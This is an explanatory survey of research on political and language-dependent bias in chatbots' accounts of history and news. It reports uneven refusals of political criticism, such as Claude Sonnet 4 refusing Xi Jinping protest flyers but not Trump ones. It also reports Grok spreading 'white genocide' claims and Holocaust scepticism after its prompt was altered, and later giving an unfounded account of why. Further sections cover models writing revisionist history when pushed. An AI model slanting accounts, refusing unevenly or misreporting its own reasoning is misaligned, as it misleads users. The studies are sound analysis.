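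In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure, and Lin and Blachez attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' refusals. Mediaweek's news report on the audit, *Study* (2026), has a headline about chatbots that "push pro-China propaganda". That may describe some of the failures, but not the refusals. The audit used only ten claims, so one unusual claim could move the figures noticeably.

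Some Western models also refuse political requests about some countries more often than others. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten models, nearly all of them American, to write political criticism. On average, they refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Two other American models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused no requests. The test didn't cover historical accounts, but a model that treats criticism of a ruler as illegal might also soften its account of what that ruler did.

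Refusals are also easier to count than subtler kinds of censorship. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a program to classify Chinese text as sanitised or not, and found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated. The program is right 91% of the time, so it can detect large differences between models but can't identify a sanitised answer with certainty.

### More liberal than Wikipedia

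In domestic politics, a model may favour a party or ideology. The Seattle strike experiment, in which Americans read either Wikipedia text or ChatGPT summaries, also measured readers' opinions, and *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. After reading, the 1,912 participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

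People who had read Wikipedia averaged 3.47. Those who had read summaries that GPT-4o wrote without any political instruction averaged 3.57. To judge the size of this gap, the researchers divided it by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary:

*d* = (3.57 − 3.47) / 0.7 ≈ 0.14

If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the AI summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, instead of 50%. The effect on any one reader is small, but many people use chatbots. Deliberately liberal summaries raised the average score to 3.67, and deliberately conservative ones lowered it to 3.36.

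The evidence for the small effect is not very strong. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the ordinary summaries had no statistically significant effect on any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect.

Even a reliable effect would show only that GPT-4o's summaries differ from Wikipedia's text, which is just one possible baseline. If a perfectly balanced account would also leave readers at 3.57, GPT-4o's summaries were neutral and Wikipedia's text was slightly conservative. Nobody in the experiment read such an account, so the data can't rule this out.

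An account can also change opinions for good reasons, so a shift in opinion is not in itself a measure of distortion. Explaining why the shipyard workers wanted more pay may well make readers more sympathetic to strikes, but leaving out the explanation would be a serious omission.

Better evidence of a lean comes from a supplementary analysis by Shu and colleagues, which found that GPT-4o's summaries tended to have a liberal framing for many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. Explaining the participants' aims might make a text about the Seattle strike sound liberal, but it should make a text about an anti-union protest sound more conservative, so it doesn't account for the liberal framing of those protests.

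Other companies' models may lean the other way. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a test with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right. This result doesn't show how many answers were biased, and it may not apply to questions about historical events, such as those of 1919, because the test covered current news.

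### Grok's instructions

Grok is also the clearest case of a change to a chatbot's instructions altering its answers. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users of the social network X asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, which caused it to "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI said this had violated its internal policies.

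On 15 May a user asked Grok how many Jews had died in the Holocaust. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reports that Grok replied that mainstream sources put the number at six million, but that it was sceptical because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". By that Sunday it was again giving the figure as six million and citing "extensive historical evidence", according to The Independent.

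The same change may also have caused the Holocaust answer, but this is less certain. Grok told a user that it did, but a chatbot has no memory of why it produced an earlier answer. It generates a plausible explanation, and by then Grok may have had access to news reports about the change. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the two were connected.

The modified prompt apparently instructed Grok to remain "skeptical of mainstream narratives" about South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that a drafting mistake had applied this instruction to every subject. Her explanation fits the timing and wording of the Holocaust answer, but the prompt text she published came from Grok, which could have got it wrong.

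NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI removed another directive from Grok's system prompt, one that had allowed it to make "politically incorrect" claims. Musk gave a different explanation for the posts, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (PolitiFact, 2025). Both explanations could be true, since an instruction that permits offensive claims makes it easier for users to obtain them.

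A chatbot's lean can appear and disappear within days. A study that questioned Grok about the Holocaust only on 15 May 2025 might have found a tendency toward denial, while one that began the following Sunday would probably have missed it. Repeating a few questions over several weeks would show whether a lean lasts.

### Chatbots against state propaganda

If chatbots generally favoured the governments that spread the most propaganda, they should often repeat those governments' false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of this that NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran in July 2026. They used 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their supporters had spread since December 2025. The researchers asked a neutral question and a leading question about each story to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot,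 Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six pointed out the mistake in a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It counted partly correct answers as failures.

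In one such failure, Meta AI said the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. A pro-Russian network had spread a video that imitated the magazine, which had never published the story. The chatbot warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first would have believed the story.

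NPR also found that the chatbots left a falsehood entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That objection matters for estimating how often people encounter such errors, but less for finding out whether a chatbot repeats propaganda when the subject comes up.

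The result is good evidence that these chatbots do not simply adopt the Russian, Chinese or Iranian version of events. It is weaker evidence about a lean in the opposite direction, because all the false stories came from rivals of the United States, so a model with a strong pro-American lean would have done well. Like the Norwegian study, this test would also need false claims that err in the other direction.

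The questions were also in English and about recent events, for which NewsGuard had already written fact-checks. NPR checked only the central claims, so it would have missed slanted framing.

Some of the failures may have come from web sources rather than from the models. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have caused the errors, or perhaps little else was available on the more obscure stories. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help show whether the sources were responsible, although a model without search may have no information about such recent events.

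## Does the language of the question change the account?

NPR and NewsGuard asked their questions in English. Someone who asks the same model the same question in Arabic or Russian may get a different account, because the model was trained on different text in each language. A *language lean* is a shift toward the version of events common among speakers of the language of the question. But answers can also get worse in some languages without favouring any side, for instance if the model was trained on little text in them. To separate the two effects, researchers have to use the same model and change only the language.

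### Who owns Ceuta?

Ceuta is a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco claims. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigned Ceuta to Spain when asked in English or Spanish but to Morocco when asked in Arabic. The paper introduces BorderLines, a test built from 251 such disputes. The questions have the form "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?" and are written in English and in each claimant's language, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages.

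The test has separate scores for factual recall, bias and consistency. Factual recall is the percentage of English answers that name the country in control. For bias, let *C* be the percentage of answers in the controlling country's language that name that country, and *N* the same percentage for answers in the other claimants' languages. Then

bias = 100 × (*C* − *N*) / *N*

Consistency is the percentage of language pairs in which the model gives the same answer, regardless of which country controls the territory. A model that answers "Spain" in every language has no bias on Ceuta and is fully consistent. If a model always named the country whose language the user wrote in, *N* would be zero and the bias would be infinite.

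The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a factual recall of 79.5%. It named the controlling country in about 77% of answers in that country's language and 63% of answers in the rivals' languages, for a bias score of 21.6. Having it begin with "As a UN peacekeeper" cut the score to 10.2, while "As a citizen of" followed by the claimant country raised it to 33.8. However, the peacekeeper phrase also lowered GPT-4's consistency on territories with no single controller from 66% to 56%.

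This bias score can't distinguish a lean from lower accuracy. Suppose a model always names the correct controller when asked in the controllers' languages, but answers at random in the others because it can't process them. With two claimants per territory, *C* would be 100 and *N* about 50. The bias score would also be about 100, even though the model has no lean towards any claimant.

The wording of the question is also ambiguous, because "a territory of" can mean that a country controls a place or that it has a right to it. Israel controls the Golan Heights, for example, but most countries regard them as Syrian. GPT-4 answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic. On Crimea, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, but added a note about the legal dispute both times. The score therefore overstates how much the two full answers on Crimea contradict each other.

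### Deaths in air strikes

Numbers are easier to compare across languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds. They picked the strikes at random from a database of armed conflicts, gave the date and place of each, and asked every question 50 times in each side's language. They also told the model to act as an expert in quantitative military history, because it then gave more exact figures.

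The estimates were 34 ± 11% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. (Kazenwadel and Steinert's 2023 preprint gave 27 ± 11%.) Each percentage is the difference between the two estimates divided by their average, so 34% could mean 10 deaths in Arabic and about 7 in Hebrew.

In both conflicts, the model reported fewer deaths when asked in the attacker's language. Poorer performance in smaller languages can't explain this, because it should have pushed the two gaps in opposite directions: Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic, but Turkish has far more than Kurdish.

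Answers in Arabic mentioned killed children six times as often as answers in Hebrew, which used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe another event, when asked in the attacker's language. When asked in Turkish, it often brought up 13 Turkish captives whom the Kurdish militant group PKK had killed in a cave.

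The difference seems to come partly from confusion between events, though to the reader it looks and works like a slant. Steinert and Kazenwadel checked Arabic news reports of the Israeli strikes and found that their death tolls agreed with the database, while GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both languages. So the model had not picked up exaggerated tolls from the Arabic press. It had probably mixed up the strikes with deadlier and more famous ones, or with totals for a whole war, which people write about more in the language of the victims. The lower Hebrew estimates might look like a cover-up, but they were on average closer to the record.

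The researchers found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. This lack of reported death tolls could explain many of the denials. A smaller check with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same trends but fewer exact figures.

### Inventors, Ukraine and Transylvania

Later studies also find language effects in newer models and on other subjects. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, who had invented the radio, the aeroplane and 19 other things with rival national claimants. They ran every prompt five times in each of twelve languages. Alexander Popov, Russia's candidate for the radio, appeared in 85% of the answers in Russian and 48% of those in other languages. Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer, appeared in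 81% of the answers in Portuguese and 66% of those in other languages. The Wright brothers appeared in nearly every answer in every language.

Asking in a claimant's own language multiplied the odds that the answer would name that person by 1.8 on average, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Lower accuracy in some languages is an unlikely explanation, because it should make models name all the rivals less often, not name one of them more often. The models presented a single inventor as settled fact in only 4.6% of answers, so the language mostly affected which rivals they mentioned. As a check, the researchers included magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants all have English as their own language, and found little or no effect.

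In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages, ten times each. One statement is that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the outbreak of the full-scale war. The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and negative numbers favour Ukraine.

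The balance was negative, meaning pro-Ukrainian, in all 112 languages. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. A Russian speaker therefore got a weaker pro-Ukrainian answer rather than the Kremlin's account. Chupilkin also gave each country a score based on its official languages. Across 35 countries, these scores correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who view Russia favourably.

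The balance closest to zero, −27.3, was in Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic. This may have little to do with Russia, since a model that only half understands a statement is likely to give it a middling rating, whichever side it supports, and that moves the balance toward zero. But the amount of text available in a language can't explain the whole pattern, because the balances in Latvian and Estonian, both small languages, are close to the one in Ukrainian, while the balance in Russian, a far bigger language, is not. Many of the statements are about causes and blame, so the scores measure opinions more than errors of fact.

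A model that tends to agree with any statement could distort a test like this. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the Tsinghua team behind the inventions test, therefore also gave the models the reverse of each proposition about the United States and China, so that this tendency cancels out. All eleven models, including the American ones, leaned more toward China in Mandarin than in English, and the language mattered about as much as the developer's country.

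*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty. Several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English, and only GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 had perfect scores in both. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both languages, so the language of the question can't explain its failure. What counts as a perfect score depends on the researchers' position on sovereignty.

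Language seems to matter less where the record is settled. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, 13 models judged 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The answers agreed almost completely across languages that Romania's wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in the country. But the answers in Hungarian differed sharply from the rest on whether Transylvania had been mostly Romanian in 1918.

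The study also found that answers vary within a single language. Across four runs of the same yes-or-no question, the models gave the same answer every time in only 75–81% of cases, depending on the language. A single contradiction between a Romanian and a Hungarian answer is therefore weak evidence that the language of the question changed the account.

Some tasks hardly depend on the language of the prompt. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored the political histories of countries, and translating the prompts for five countries had little effect. One possible reason is that the models often reasoned in English anyway. Numerical scores may also hide differences that would appear in a written account.

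### A close reading in Finnish, Swedish and English

In *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) read chatbots' answers to look for changes in the account that no score picks up. Between August 2025 and January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat, in Finnish, Swedish and English, about climate policy, colonialism and NATO in the Nordic countries. After the first round, they revised their prompts to draw out competing stories about the past. They did not compare the answers with a fixed reference account.

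The model and the wording of the prompt made a clear difference to the answers, but the language did so only occasionally. For example, when asked in Swedish about the history of defending peace in the Nordic countries, ChatGPT wrote that it had also meant building a strong defence to deter attack. On a question about Shell's past in the region, Mistral's English answer was more critical than the others.

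The first of these may come from the translation. The Swedish prompt uses the noun *försvar*, which is also the usual word for a country's military defence, and Pelevina and Mervaala suspect that this led to the military answer. The questions about the "responsibility" of the forest industry have a similar problem. In English the word can mean blame, but the Finnish prompt uses *vastuullisuus*, which suggests responsible conduct and is common in company reports. Even a good translation can slightly change the meaning of a question.

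One difference was plainly an error. ChatGPT and DeepSeek misread *ilmastoestäminen*, the Finnish word for climate obstructionism, as obstructing climate change itself, which is nearly the opposite. Adding the English term in brackets solved the problem. Someone who saw only the answers might have mistaken the error for a bias toward polluters in Finnish.

A reading like this can establish that a certain kind of answer exists and show how it works. It can also find omissions that nobody thought to put on a checklist. For example, Pelevina and Mervaala noticed that the views of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of the far north, were almost absent unless the prompt mentioned Indigenous peoples. But "occasionally" doesn't give a rate, and without counts from repeated runs one can't tell whether Mistral is usually more critical of Shell in English or just was that time. The finding that language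 played a small role is also weak, because Finland and Sweden joined NATO within a year of each other and have no great quarrel over their recent past. That left less room for answers to differ between their languages than between Hebrew and Arabic.

### Wars in Wikipedia's language editions

Chatbots' accounts may lean differently in different languages because people tell different stories in each language and models learn them all. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, measured such differences in Wikipedia. They took articles on 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900 in 20 language editions and translated them into English. A program then picked out who did what to whom and scored the verbs. In "Jack trapped Alice", for instance, Jack has more power and agency (capacity to act) than Alice. For each battle, the researchers compared the scores of the side that spoke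 the edition's language with those of its enemy.

The Russian, Japanese and Hebrew editions portrayed their own side as having more power and agency than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions portrayed theirs as having less. The latter portrayals can still be sympathetic, since they often describe people who resisted and failed. When none of the combatants spoke the edition's language, the accounts were much alike, with similarity scores of 0.7 to 0.9.

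Some of the difference is accurate description, because an army that loses will be the subject of weaker verbs. The Japanese side won 61% of its battles and the Arabic-speaking side 31%. Across the 20 editions, the win rate correlates with the gap in power at 0.95. But several editions, including the Russian and the Arabic, still differed from the English one after the researchers adjusted for the outcome of each battle.

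These results are about Wikipedia, and nobody has shown that they carry over to chatbots. If they do, a model's account of a war should change mainly in the languages of the countries that fought it. Chupilkin's scores don't fit this very well, because Swedish and Mandarin differ by 11 points although neither Sweden nor China is a combatant in Ukraine. But those scores measure agreement with political statements rather than the verbs in battle reports, and models learn from much more than Wikipedia.

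In the study of inventions, Guey and colleagues made a more direct check by measuring the length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in each language. Accounting for length barely reduced the effect of the language, so the lean does not come simply from longer articles about national heroes. It could still come from how those articles, or other texts in the language, present the inventors.

For the air strikes, differing reports could explain the denials in Turkish but not the inflated death tolls.

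### Six chatbots and the BBC

The other explanation is that chatbots are worse in some languages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's news. The questions came from the BBC's services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish over two weeks in February 2026. Average accuracy was 89–91% in five of the languages and 79% in Hindi, where all six chatbots did worst. The chatbots were therefore not generally less accurate in languages other than English. The BBC's Hindi service carries more local news, which is harder, but that explains only part of the gap.

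The chatbots understood and wrote Hindi well but had trouble with web search. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the chatbots used a figure of 10–12% from English pages about a different period and group. Across all six languages, more than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source.

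This study covers current news, where chatbots depend on search. Without search, their accuracy was only 51–61%. For events from decades ago, they can also rely on their training text, so the gap for Hindi could be smaller or larger.

The example of the sailors shows that poor performance can slant an account in a particular direction. When search returns an English article instead of a Hindi one, the user gets the English-language account of an Indian subject. The answers in Hindi and English will then agree, which would raise a consistency score like the one in BorderLines.

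### Telling a lean from lower accuracy

A drop in accuracy from one language to another does not show which side the errors favour. Suppose a researcher collects 100 true-or-false claims about wars between two countries, A and B. The correct answer suits A's national story for half of the claims and B's for the other half. The following results are invented.

| Language of the questions | Correct when the truth suits A | Correct when the truth suits B | Overall | Likely explanation |
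|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | Good knowledge, no lean |
| A's language, first model | 46 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 70% | A lean toward A |
| A's language, second model | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | Lower accuracy |

Both models lose 20 points in A's language, but only the first model's errors favour A. Asking in B's language as well would strengthen the test, since a model that favours the side whose language is used should then make errors that favour B. If its errors still favour A, the model favours A regardless of the language. The 22 July study used one-sided prompts in Norwegian and English, so it could compare accuracy between the languages but not which side the errors favoured.

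Another check would be to ask questions in which neither country has a stake, such as the dates of a distant war. A model that is merely weak in a language should do badly on those too.

The two causes can occur together, as they probably did in the Khmer answers about the Khmer Rouge, which were often wrong and sometimes nationalist. By the test above, these answers would count as showing both a lean and lower accuracy. If scarce text caused both problems, the remedy would be more and better text in Khmer. A lean in a language with plenty of text would need a different remedy.

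It is also unclear whether the language has its effect when a model reads the question or when it writes the answer, because the models in the study of inventions replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time. Guey and colleagues propose varying the language of the question while keeping the language of the answer the same. If Popov still appears more often when the question is in Russian and the answer is in English, the language of the question is enough to produce the effect.

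## How the user's request changes the account

Even within one language, a chatbot's account of an event can depend on the request. Someone who asks what happened in Seattle in 1919 leaves the choice of version to the model, but someone who asks for a speech by Mayor Hanson has already chosen his. The model can then write "we have defeated a revolution" without presenting it as history. *Compliance* is writing a version because the user requested it, and *assertion* is presenting a version as true to someone who wants to know what happened. Both can produce the same sentences, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the answer alone.

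### Five hundred events, eleven kinds of request

Ortu and colleagues tested both kinds of request with HistoricalMisinfo, their collection of 500 contested events, more than half of which date from the Cold War. For the 1979 war between China and Vietnam, the factual account describes a large Chinese ground offensive into Vietnam, while the revisionist account follows official Chinese statements and calls the war a "self-defensive counterattack".

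For each event, an AI model wrote eleven neutral prompts seeking accurate information, each in a different form: a plain answer, a textbook chapter, a data record, a correction to a newspaper draft, a news article, a social media post, a commemorative speech, arguments for and against a claim, a museum label, a policy brief and a fact check. The researchers then had these 5,500 prompts rewritten to push for the revisionist version, for instance by asking for a patriotic perspective or a defence of the country against false accusations.

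Five small or medium-sized models answered the prompts. Three AI graders compared each answer with both reference accounts and decided by majority vote whether it passed as factual. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts pushing for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
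| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

Qwen3 failed 13.9% of the neutral prompts and 94.5% of the pushed ones. So for at least 80.6% of the combinations of event and text type, it passed when asked neutrally and failed when pushed, which a lack of knowledge can't explain. Mistral's poor result under neutral prompts may be due more to its size than to its maker, since it has less than a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

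Ortu and colleagues describe a failure as an answer that is no closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. But they instructed graders to also fail an answer that was closer to the factual account if it did not at least implicitly reject the revisionist version, or if its wording did not match the gravity of the event.

### Few denials, many softer faults

The graders also placed each failed answer on a four-point scale. The examples below are invented answers about the 1979 war.

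| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Endorses the revisionist version as fact | "In 1979 China defended itself against Vietnamese aggression." |
| 2 | Softens or omits the core of the event | "In 1979 tensions led to incidents on the border between China and Vietnam." |
| 3 | Treats both versions as equally valid, or neutrally supplies opposing views on request | "China calls the war a counterattack, Vietnam calls it an invasion, and both have a case." |
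| 4 | Admits the core facts, with some hedging or small errors | "China sent a large force into Vietnam, though its reasons may have been partly defensive." |

Depending on the model, 60–85% of the failed answers scored 2 or 3, and only 1.6–16.2% scored 1, the score for endorsing the revisionist version. Even if the 16.2% is Mistral's, only about 5% of its answers to neutral prompts endorsed that version (16.2% of the 31.6% that failed). Most of the remaining failures scored 4, so the graders rejected these answers as not factual and then rated them mostly factual.

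One reason for the pattern is that softening is easier than denial. A model can soften its account of Chinese troops entering Vietnam just by choosing a milder noun, but to deny that they entered, it would have to contradict most of what people have written about the war.

The grading rules contribute too. An answer scores 1 only if it presents the false version as objective truth, but it can score 2 for lacking words such as "killed" or "starved", or for using a phrase such as "deaths occurred". One fault can therefore get the same score as a much more serious one. Ortu and colleagues give the examples of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" and a famine "agricultural difficulties".

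### Museum labels and fact checks

Under neutral prompts, social media posts, museum labels and debate arguments had the worst results, while fact checks, policy briefs and book chapters had the best. Ortu and colleagues suggest that brevity and persuasive purposes encourage revisionist framing. Brevity must matter somewhat, since a post had 280 characters and a museum label about 80 words, while a textbook chapter could run to 1,000 words. A short text has to leave out most of what happened, and the graders may count an omission as softening.

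The tasks also differ in how much information the prompt contains. A fact-check prompt includes the claims, so the model only has to judge them, whereas a model writing a museum label has to decide what belongs on it. The label prompt that produced the invented dam breach didn't name the Kyshtym disaster. If other label prompts were as vague, some of the failures come from the prompts. Researchers could separate the effect of the label format from that of a vague prompt by naming the event and asking the same model for an 80-word museum label and an 80-word plain answer.

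The debate results are the hardest to interpret. The prompt asked for balanced arguments for and against a claim, in one paragraph each, but an answer passed only if it left the reader understanding that the factual version was correct. A model that followed the prompt and wrote two good paragraphs could therefore fail for not adding a verdict. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that debates are harder to grade because they include both sides.

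### One event from Iran

Iran has the highest failure rate of any country under neutral prompts, 52.7%, but the collection contains only one Iranian event. Five models each answered eleven kinds of request about it, and 29 of the 55 answers failed. Taiwan and Bangladesh have the lowest rate, zero, also with one event each. With so few events, one difficult or badly described episode can put a country at either end of the ranking.

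Seven of the 45 countries and regions supply 84.2% of the entries, so their rates are more informative. They range from 11.4% for Germany and 12.2% for Russia and the Soviet Union to 22.1% for North Korea and 38.4% for Guinea, which has 50 events. As one explanation, Ortu and colleagues suggest that models are more susceptible to revisionist versions of events that are sparsely documented in English.

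Guinea fits that explanation, but a model with little information about Guinea would also leave out important facts, and the graders would fail it even if it had learned none of the government's version. The reference accounts may also be weaker, because no professional historians helped to compile them. The title of one sample entry dates Guinea's Cultural Revolution to 1960, perhaps a misprint for "1960s", but its factual account says the revolution began in 1968. If the prompts repeated the wrong year, they dated the revolution eight years too early.

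### Writing a version and asserting it

Ortu and colleagues call the failure rates above 80% a "systemic robustness failure". The rates show that these models usually write the one-sided text a user requests, but a model that does this well will almost always fail the first check, because that check requires it to reject the version it was told to write.

The instructions for the four-point scale are more lenient. If the user requested the revisionist version, the answer should score 1 only if it states that version as fact. A lot of ordinary persuasive writing does this and would still score 1. In the researchers' example, a user asks the model to argue that the earth is flat, and the reply "The earth is flat" scores 1, though a debater given the same task would probably begin similarly.

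| Request | What a one-sided answer mainly shows |
|---|---|
| "What happened in 1979?" | Assertion |
| "Write a museum label about the 1979 war." | Assertion, since visitors will take the label as fact |
| "Give one argument for and one against the claim that China acted in self-defence." | Little, unless the model was also asked for a conclusion |
| "Isn't it true that China was only defending itself?" | Willingness to accept the user's belief |
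| "Write a patriotic speech defending China's actions." | Compliance |

The high rates combine all eleven kinds of request, from plain questions to speeches. Plain questions and fact checks in which the user pushes a particular account matter most for ordinary users, because a person with strong convictions may ask one sincerely and take the answer as confirmation. Separate rates for these requests would show how often the models mislead the person asking and how often they only write what the person asked them to write.

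Ghostwriting can still do harm, because someone who sees the post on social media doesn't see the prompt. A model could reduce the harm by adding a note that historians reject the text's central claim. Whether it should refuse altogether depends on the subject and the purpose. A teacher may want a Soviet-style statement about Kyshtym for pupils to compare with the facts, but it is harder to think of a good use for new arguments for Holocaust denial.

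Compliance may also vary more among large commercial models than these five results suggest. An index from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2026), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, covers six companies' models and more than 25,000 chats. According to JNS, a Jewish news agency, one task was to summarise an article that denied the Holocaust and write talking points supporting it. Models scored higher if they refused and explained why. Claude scored 80 out of 100 on the whole index, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21. These scores cover 37 topics, including Zionism and extremism, so they are not compliance rates. But together with GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories, they make it doubtful that nearly every model would write nearly any revisionist text.

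A model that writes the account of whichever side the user names is following instructions and doesn't favor either side. If it readily wrote the Chinese account of the 1979 Sino-Vietnamese War but refused to write the Vietnamese one, that would be evidence that it favors the Chinese side.

### One event, two narrators

A user can also ask for a point of view without asking for a falsehood. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) had GPT-4o describe 197 events from 2000 to 2025 in the voices of two characters, one directly affected by the event and one more distant from it. For a 2019 mine collapse in Afghanistan, the characters were a survivor, who says "I lost friends", and a government official, who calls for stronger oversight of mining.

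The researchers also had the model describe each event without a character. A program could tell the characters' accounts from these plain ones more than 92% of the time, so asking for a character clearly changed the text. But the two characters' accounts of an event rarely contradicted each other. Another program estimated the probability of a contradiction, which averaged only 0.070.

Lamia and colleagues report that this average is significantly above zero and treat it as evidence that the characters' positions shape the account. But a probability can't be negative, so its average will be above zero for almost any pair of texts. A better baseline would be the average for pairs of accounts by the same character, which would show how much contradiction arises by chance.

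The program's estimate was as high as 0.83 in some cases. One of the most contradictory pairs of accounts concerned the governor of Illinois, who commuted 167 death sentences in 2003. The relative of a murder victim says it felt as though justice had been erased, and a campaigner for criminal justice calls it an act of moral courage. They agree about what the governor did but disagree about whether he was right. A reader who saw only one account would still get a partial picture.

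The directly affected characters also scored higher on what the researchers call exaggeration, the use of language that GPT-4o associated with their roles. They averaged 0.458, compared with 0.384 for the more distant characters. If the differences between the paired scores follow a bell curve, the directly affected character scored higher in about two-thirds of events. This may be caricature, but real survivors probably also write more personally than officials do. Comparing the model's accounts with real testimony would help settle the question.

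Differences in grammar were smaller. Directly affected characters used slightly more passive constructions on average, but this varied a lot from event to event. The passive can hide who did something, as when a North Korean military official says that a missile test "was carried out with precision". The mine survivor mostly uses active verbs.

The model was following the prompt, which told it whose voice to use. Its answers are therefore weak evidence of the account it would give someone who asked what happened in the mine.

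### A casually curious user

Between October and December 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues posed as a "casually curious" person who had heard of a conspiracy theory and asked seven chatbots about it. Five of the nine theories were long-standing, such as the claim that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The other four concerned recent news. The researchers asked 5 to 15 scripted questions about each theory and coded the answers by hand.

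For most theories, the chatbots described the claim and countered it with facts. Perplexity did so most consistently. Google's Gemini often avoided political questions with a stock reply. Grok's "Fun Mode" was the most likely to present a theory as a serious possibility, and when asked about 11 September, it recommended websites that promote the theory.

The murder of President John F. Kennedy in 1963 was the exception. All the chatbots described the conspiracy theories at length and were largely non-committal. They often put theories about the CIA or the Mafia alongside the finding of the Warren Commission, the official inquiry, that Lee Harvey Oswald was the killer. They also encouraged the user to investigate further. One reply from ChatGPT mentioned possible CIA involvement in its first sentence, before naming Oswald.

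FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies have concentrated their safeguards on racism and on traumatic or politically prominent subjects. For example, even Fun Mode did not support false claims of Israeli involvement in the 2001 attacks. But the safeguards are not public, and the training text could also explain the difference, because people have published speculation about Kennedy's death for six decades.

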